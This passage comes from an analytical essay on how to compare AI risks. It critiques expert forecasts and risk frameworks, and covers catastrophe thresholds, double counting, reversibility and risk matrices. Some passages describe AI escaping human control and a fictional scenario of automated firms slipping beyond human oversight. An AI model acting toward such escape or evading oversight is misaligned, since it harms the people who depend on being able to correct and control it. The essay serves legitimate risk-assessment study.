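Participants also disagreed about what responsibility means. Saeri and colleagues used a single rating to cover having a duty to act, being able to act, and helping to cause the harm. One expert thought that blaming regulators for AI fraud was like blaming judges for crime. Another argued that call-centre operators should protect workers whom chatbots displace, and that chatbot makers owe those workers no more than solar-panel makers owe coal miners. The dispute is partly about who ought to pay, so more data wouldn't settle it.

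### What counts as a catastrophe?

The top level of the scale covers harms of very different sizes, so a 17% chance of one catastrophe may be far worse than a 21% chance of another. Human extinction falls in the same category as a $100 billion loss, the study's financial threshold. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

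The financial threshold matters especially for job loss. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, their combined loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

Not everyone thought of a catastrophe as a single event, either. One expert on cyberattacks divided the $100 billion by five years and argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, while someone who imagines one enormous attack might put it at 2%. If 16 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had said 100% and the other 68 had said 2%, the average would still have been 21%. The real answers were probably less divided, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most sharply about how likely the worst outcomes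 were.

The effect of mitigations is harder still to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly because they feared that details such as a budget would sway the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured a duty to report accidents, while another might have pictured an international agreement on testing.

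They also didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. Without knowing how the risks are correlated, we can say only that the chance of at least one catastrophe from weapons, power centralization, competition or misaligned AI is between 21% and 73%.

### Causes listed beside their effects

Even 73% could be a misleading upper limit, because the same disaster may be counted under several risks. The 24 risks include dangerous capabilities (about 22% under business as usual), competitive dynamics (17%) and governance failure (about 14%). These three closely match the suspected common causes, but are listed alongside the harms they are supposed to cause.

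If a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator intervenes, and a terrorist uses the model to make a deadly virus, an expert could reasonably count the disaster under all three of these entries, as well as under weapons and cyberattacks. Adding up the four entries would then count the same deaths four times.

Experts handled this problem in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another rated the lack of transparency in AI systems low because its bad effects were "better captured by follow-on risks". Both approaches are sensible, but averaging the resulting ratings produces a number with no clear meaning. The high ratings for competition and governance failure are good evidence that many specialists believe in shared causes, but they can't show how much of the harm each cause accounts for.

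### Forecasting tournaments

The Delphi participants are specialists in AI risk, and some of them volunteered for the study. People who choose this work may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that brought both groups together between June and October 2022. It was run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. According to Saeri and colleagues, estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But those forecasters were considering the deaths of about 800 million people, not one million. Most disasters that would count in the Delphi study would kill far fewer people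 than that.

Superforecasters may also have been too complacent about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in 2022 they gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters could still be right about the danger, because people may cope with AI even if it improves faster than forecast. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hopes to learn more about this once its questions about 2030 have answers.

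Discussion may not bring the two sides closer together. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. This gap is much larger than any in the Delphi table, so ratings may depend far more on which experts are asked than on which risk they are rating.

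### The newest forecasts

The institute also regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

One question the panel answered is close enough to the Delphi study for a rough check: the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

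That is less than the 21% the Delphi experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though the panel's question covered every kind of AI-driven event and required only 50 deaths. The Delphi figures therefore look too high for single events, but may be more reasonable for damage that builds up over five years. The panel most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

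The panel's forecasters also considered two futures. In the slow one, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. This comparison comes closer than the Delphi study to testing for a common cause, because the same people estimated several risks while one condition, the pace of AI progress, changed.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
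|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert also sees a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming any pace of progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two.

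The panel therefore expects faster progress to increase security threats and the risk of mass death, and probably power concentration too. Forecasters explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. But it isn't the only cause of these risks. Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expect them to more than double by 2031 even if progress is slow. These forecasts are still opinions about hypothetical futures, and the forecasters may all have read the same arguments about the danger of speed.

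The institute's next survey covered the benefits of AI. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The panel also expects rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries from about 2% a year now to 5%, but to hardly change people's satisfaction with their lives.

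A rough calculation compares these benefits with the danger. Rapid progress adds 4 percentage points to the chance that a catastrophe kills more than 800 million people by 2050, which amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. Saving about 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases would take roughly 29 years to offset those deaths. But the calculation leaves out every other disease, and the same experts expect Americans to live ten years longer in 2100 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. The result also depends heavily on the 4 points. If rapid progress added only half a point, the expected deaths would fall to 4 million and take less than four years to offset.

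## What would a framework for comparing the five risks have to contain?

Even if experts agreed on the probability of every AI disaster, a government would still have to decide whether ten million lost jobs were worse than a 1% chance of a deadly pandemic. A framework for comparing risks specifies what to estimate, in which units and over what period, so that people who reach different answers can find out why. Researchers have published dozens of frameworks for AI risk, but they designed most of them to classify risks rather than compare them.

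### What existing frameworks offer

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into four sources: malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organisations, and rogue AIs that escape human control. It also describes how the sources combine. In one example, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. In another, a hurried research team mistakes gains in general ability for gains in safety and so speeds up AI development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting systems.

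Because the four sources are causes, some harms appear under unexpected headings. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss mass unemployment under the AI race and the concentration of power under malicious use. Asking whether the AI race is worse than malicious use would therefore mean comparing a group of harms that includes job loss and war with one that includes bioterrorism and dictatorship.

Bengio and colleagues group AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They chose to limit their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control and labour markets, but none on arms races or power concentration, so its contents page is not a complete list of the risks compared here.

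In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale harms by who is accountable for them. They ask in turn whether a unified group created the AI, and whether that group expected a major impact, expected harm, intended harm, and was acting for a state. The answers lead to six types, ranging from harm that nobody in particular is responsible for to a state's use of AI as a weapon.

Every possible harm fits somewhere in this scheme, but Critch and Russell point out that completeness is easy to achieve. Dividing harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete. In their view, a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Theirs helps a government work out whom to regulate. For example, a much larger version of the break-in at Hugging Face would probably belong under "bigger than expected", along with laboratory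 leaks, so the obvious people to regulate would be those who run the tests.

The widest collection is Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It classifies risks by cause (a person or an AI, on purpose or not, before or after release) and separately by the kind of harm. The average document covered only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of harm. The same word also had different meanings in different documents. "Privacy" might refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

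Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, and we can't infer this from the number of entries. For example, only 3% of the documents mention the welfare of AI systems, but that figure reflects how few authors had considered the subject and isn't evidence of how much it matters.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six risks by seven features:

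- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task
- whether a person or an AI acts
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the harm follows a simple chain of events
- whether it spreads to outsiders
- whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect

The paper also traces each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. With biological weapons, the hazard is a model that contains knowledge of how to make them, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

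These features describe the kind of risk, but not how severe it is or whether people could recover from it. Some of the labels are also puzzling. The paper describes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", its term for harm that falls mainly on those directly involved, but a pandemic started by a biological weapon could harm many other people.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* combines three causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic effects) with levels of severity from local to existential. It treats competition as one of several "amplifiers" that make all the other risks worse. It also explains why an amplifier may be weak in some industries. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety, because regulators demand trials and injured patients can sue. An assessor therefore has to consider the institutions around competition when estimating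 its effect.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete method, adapted from one that engineers have long used for reactors and spacecraft. An assessor imagines how a feature of an AI system might lead to harm, breaks that path into steps, and estimates the chance of each. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 4% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 10% chance that the misuse succeeds. The chance of harm is 50% × 4% × 10%, or 0.2%. The assessor assigns this result to a broad band, since a precise figure would be misleading, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each step.

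This method assesses one AI system or family of systems at a time. It is suited to assessing whether a model might help a terrorist, but less suited to assessing the risk of mass unemployment, because the job losses would come from thousands of systems in thousands of companies, and each system might look harmless by itself.

| Framework | Sorts risks by | What it adds to a comparison | Main omission |
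|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the danger | Examples of one source making another worse | A separate list of harms |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunction or systemic effect | A review of the evidence | Sections on arms races and power concentration |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable | Whom to regulate | Probability and severity |
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause and kind of harm | A check for missing risks | Probability, severity and interactions |
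| *Dimensional Characterization* | Seven features | Steps from hazard to harm | Severity and reversibility |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Cause and severity | Shared causes kept apart from harms | A common unit of harm |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Features of an AI system | Bands for probability and severity | Harm from many systems together |

### Count each harm once

A good framework would list causes and outcomes separately. The Delphi study put both in one list.

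An assessor could instead record the hundred deaths in the earlier drone-swarm example once, under loss of control, and mark both competition and weak regulation as causes. The assessor could then add up deaths across the five risks without counting these twice.

The contributions of different causes cannot simply be added together. If an accident killed a hundred people, and either less rivalry or stricter rules would have prevented it, then each change alone would have saved a hundred lives, but both together would still have saved only a hundred.

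### Agree on the endpoint and the period

Two people who estimate the chance of a "catastrophe" may have very different events in mind.

| Where the definition comes from | Example or threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 safety policy | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| The Delphi study | More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses |
| *Dimensional Characterization* | Several million deaths |
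| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | About 10% of the world's people affected |

An attack that killed 20,000 people would be a catastrophe under Anthropic's definition, but under the others it would count only if it also caused very large economic losses. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for its threshold. Without such a reason, a company could argue for a higher threshold to make its own model look less dangerous.

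Anthropic's policy also counted only harm "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh points out that this excludes a war that an AI arms race contributed to. It also excludes harm that several models cause together when each is safe enough alone. A comparison using this definition would understate the risks from arms races and gradual loss of control, even if its probability estimates were accurate.

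The framework needs more than one endpoint for existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain influence over their future. Avoiding one of these doesn't mean avoiding the others. For example, people might live long, comfortable lives without their decisions making any difference.

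The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 10% chance of happening within five years and a 40% chance within 25. Comparing a five-year estimate for cyberattacks with a 25-year estimate for loss of control can therefore rank them in the wrong order simply because the periods differ.

Assessing a long period may even change which risk an assessor sees. In a fictional story by Critch and Russell, software helps managers and soon replaces them. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job. Goods become cheaper, life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their rivals' prices.

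Automated firms in construction, freight, materials and manufacturing then trade increasingly with one another, until together they need nothing from people. Auditors can't follow what the firms are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the firms still serve humanity. The firms eventually use up farmland and drinking water, but by then people depend on them, and shutting them down would mean decades of hardship at best.

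Someone assessing the risks in this story would record mild job loss if they looked five years ahead and a loss of control if they looked forty years ahead. The story is a good reason to make every comparison over both a short and a long period, though it isn't evidence that these events will happen.

### Use more than one unit

Wisakanto and colleagues describe severity in several units, including deaths, money and unemployment. Their lowest level of harm starts at one death, $10 million of damage or 300 people out of work for a year or more. The next starts at 20 deaths, $200 million or 6,000 people out of work. They chose the numbers of deaths first, then converted them into other units.

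The table therefore contains an exchange rate. At both levels, one death is as bad as a loss of $10 million, or as 300 people losing a year's work. The Delphi study's thresholds make one death equivalent to $100,000, and those in Anthropic's 2023 policy make it equivalent to very roughly $100 million, so the choice of definition can change the answer by a factor of roughly a thousand. An assessor who uses such thresholds to compare a cyberattack with a pandemic is putting a price on a life, although nobody proposed them for that purpose.

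Power concentration is the hardest of the five risks to fit into such a table. Wisakanto and colleagues' table has no row for lost rights or political influence. Their workbook lists unprecedented social control and oppression as an example of extreme harm but gives no way to measure it. The table might therefore show almost no harm from a dictator who took over without bloodshed and kept the economy growing.

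An assessor could measure power concentration by counting the people who lose the ability to remove their rulers and estimating for how long. If 50 million people lost it for ten years, the total would be 500 million person-years. This measure is crude and would miss a company that dominated a market or bought political influence. But leaving power concentration out of the comparison would amount to scoring its harm as zero.

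### Ask what can be undone, and for whom

In a 2002 paper, the risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn argued that probability and damage aren't enough to evaluate a risk. They also considered how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether people can reverse it, how long it stays hidden, and whether it falls unfairly on some groups. They developed these criteria for dangers such as floods, chemicals and climate change, but the criteria fit AI well.

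Harms differ in how far they can be reversed. A bank can repay stolen money, but nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic. Many harms can be only partly reversed. A displaced worker who finds a new job after three years has still lost three years' pay, and may have lost a house or a marriage as well.

Assessors also need to ask who would repair the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse recovery separately from prevention, but warn that both may depend on the same institutions. Elections and courts might in principle reverse a seizure of power, but an assessor shouldn't count on the courts if the people who seized power also control them.

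Two harms of the same total size may also fall on different people. A $1 billion loss might cost 100 million customers $10 each, or 20,000 workers $50,000 each. Most people would think the workers' loss was worse. It would seem even more unfair if the workers had no say in the decision while someone else collected the profits. A framework should therefore record who suffers a harm, who benefits from the activity that causes it, and who could have prevented it.

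### An example in which the order changes twice

A made-up comparison shows how much reversibility and links between risks can matter. Suppose risk A has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and risk B has a 1% chance of doing 500. A might be a wave of job losses and B an engineered pandemic, though the numbers aren't estimates of either. The expected harm is 6 units for A (60% × 10) and 5 units for B (1% × 500). By this measure, a government that can afford to prevent only one should choose A.

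Now suppose society could undo half of A's harm, perhaps by retraining workers, but none of B's. Preventing A would then avoid only 3 units of lasting harm, while preventing B would still avoid 5, so B comes first.

Finally, suppose A makes B more likely, for instance because some of the people who lose their jobs turn to terrorism. B has a 1.4% chance if A happens and a 0.4% chance if A doesn't. The overall chance of B is still 60% × 1.4% + 40% × 0.4% = 1%. But preventing A would now also cut the chance of B from 1% to 0.4%, which saves another 0.6% × 500 = 3 units. Preventing A saves 6 units in all, so A comes first again.

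| What the comparison includes | Saved by preventing A | Saved by preventing B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and size of harm | 6 | 5 |
| The same, without harm that society can undo | 3 | 5 |
| The same, with A's effect on B | 6 | 5 |

The last step assumes that A causes B. If the two only shared a cause, as in the earlier example of a world with a good and a bad state, preventing A would not affect B, and the correct figures would be 3 and 5.

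Adding the 6 and the 5 would also be wrong, because 3 of B's units are also in A's total. Preventing both A and B would save 8 units.

### Compare measures as well as risks

To prevent a risk, governments have to choose measures, which cost money and may make other risks worse. If the measure that prevents A also did 2 units of harm by giving a few companies more power, it would prevent only 4 units of harm overall. Preventing B would then be better.

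Costs can also change the order. If the measure against A costs $3 billion and the measure against B costs $1 billion, the first saves 2 units per billion dollars and the second saves 5. A ranking of the risks that leaves out costs would therefore be a poor guide to spending.

### Show how uncertain the order is

The figure for B in the example is based on a probability of 1%. For a new kind of disaster, an honest expert might put the probability anywhere between 0.5% and 3%. Suppose preventing A removes 60% of B's probability, as in the example, whatever that probability is. Preventing A would then save 3 units plus 60% of B's expected harm. If we ignore costs and side effects, A comes first when B's probability is below 1.5%, and B comes first when it is higher.

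This is more useful than a bare ranking because the government learns that the experts' range is too wide to settle the order, and that it should fund research into B's probability before trying to estimate A's more precisely.

An estimate of 1% calculated from thousands of years of reactor operation deserves more trust than one that someone guessed after reading a scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to record how good their evidence is and how far the result would change if a key assumption were wrong.

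Some of their other rules could distort a comparison. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest well-justified estimate. When it combines several scenarios into one result, it reports the most dangerous. This makes sense for a warning system, because an average could hide a serious danger. But if an assessor imagines fifty ways for an AI to escape control and only five ways for it to concentrate power, perhaps because more people have written stories about the first, the most extreme case will probably be among the fifty. Loss of control may then look worse only because the assessor considered more scenarios for it.

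### The trouble with a single score

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination a score or a colour. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can give a higher score to a smaller risk. He warned that when the likelier harms are also the milder ones, matrices could be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The five AI risks seem to roughly fit this pattern, with some likely but recoverable harms and some unlikely but enormous ones.

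The matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues use can make this mistake. It scores risks from 0 to 9. Consider two attacks:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 3 million | 4 million |
| Expected deaths | 27,000 | 8,000 |
| Score in the matrix | 6 | 7 |

Both probabilities fall in the band from 0.1% to 1%, so the matrix treats them as equal. The death tolls are close, but only Y's reaches the next severity level, which begins at 3.5 million. Y therefore gets the higher score, even though X has more than three times as many expected deaths.

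Wisakanto and colleagues don't want anyone to use the score by itself, because a single measure for a whole system "loses critical information". So they also report results for six areas of society, such as public health and infrastructure, and keep a record of every scenario. Their broad bands are a reasonable response to the lack of data. But a minister who is short of time may look only at the highest score.

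A better formula would avoid the errors that come from bands, but any single scale has deeper problems. It requires weighing deaths against lost jobs and lost political freedom, and people disagree about the weights because they value different things. A total also doesn't show which harms were measured well and which were guessed, and it tends to leave out harms that can't be counted.

Supporters of a single scale can reasonably reply that a government can spend each dollar only once, so it has to weigh deaths against jobs whether or not it writes down the exchange rate. If officials refuse to calculate a total, the public won't be able to see how they made the trade-off.

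### A profile without a total

One way to meet this objection is to publish the separate estimates first, and use exchange rates only where a decision depends on them. The US Environmental Protection Agency did something similar in *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature and economic harm, and didn't merge the four rankings. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas, came near the top for cancer, although it does almost nothing to forests or rivers.

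The next table sketches such a profile for the five AI risks. It leaves out probabilities, and many of its entries are matters of judgement.

| | Job loss | Power concentration | Security threats | Arms races | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Jobs and wages | No agreed unit | Deaths and money | Deaths and money | Deaths, money and lost influence |
| Can people undo it? | Often, if new work appears | Less easily the longer it lasts | Money yes, deaths no | Not deaths in war | Yes after small incidents, perhaps never after large ones |
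| Who may suffer first? | Young workers in exposed jobs | Opponents of those in power | Users of badly defended systems | People in and near the rival states | People who depend on the system |
| Best evidence so far | Payroll records | Comparisons with oil states and coups | Records of attacks | History and game theory | Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in |
| Other risks it may worsen | Power concentration | Job loss | Arms races | Security threats and loss of control | Security threats and arms races |

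Of the five risks, job loss has the best data and power concentration the worst. If officials added up only what they could measure, they would probably spend too much on job loss and too little on power concentration, regardless of which was more dangerous.

People can use a profile to rank risks without a formula. In 2001, Keith Florig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described a method for ranking very different risks, which they developed using an imaginary middle school. Analysts write a short summary of each risk, covering the same features, such as expected deaths, the delay before any harm appears and how well scientists understand the danger. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group and then rank them again. They also say how much each feature matters to them, so that they can compare their overall ranking with the one their weights produce.

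In a companion study, 218 risk managers tried the method. The rankings from their overall judgements were reasonably similar to those calculated from the weights they gave each feature. The managers also tended to agree on the order of the risks even when they disagreed about how much each feature mattered. These results are encouraging, but the managers were ranking risks such as school bus crashes and lightning strikes, which have decades of records. A group discussing superintelligence would have no such records, and its members might agree only because they had all read the same summary.

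A government can also use a risk's profile to decide how to handle it without ranking it against the others. Klinke and Renn sorted risks into classes named after figures from Greek myth. A Cyclops, named after the one-eyed giant, is a risk whose possible damage is clear but whose probability is not. An AI-designed pandemic fits this class, and the sensible response is to learn more about the probability while preparing for the worst. A Pythia, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a risk whose probability and damage are both unclear. Power concentration probably belongs here, which favours precautions that keep decisions reversible. A Cassandra, named after the prophet nobody believed, is a risk that people neglect because its harm comes late. Gradual loss of control may be one of these, and the response would be to keep public attention on it.

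Sometimes a government still has to choose between measures that help in different ways. Suppose one measure would save 1,000 lives, while another would save 100 lives and keep 200,000 people from losing a year's work. The government can choose between them without an exact exchange rate. Since the first measure saves 900 more lives, it is better if one death is worse than about 222 people losing a year's work. The severity table of Wisakanto and colleagues uses a rate of 300, which would favour the first measure. Someone who prefers a rate of 100 would choose the second, and could see that the disagreement comes from the rate.

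Whoever settles that question gains power. Kasirzadeh notes that setting a threshold for catastrophe raises the question of who has the authority to put a value on human life, and recommends international groups that include ethicists and economists as well as AI researchers. Wisakanto and colleagues add that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results. An AI company might choose weights that made its own products look safe, so it would be better for a public body to set the weights and publish its reasons.
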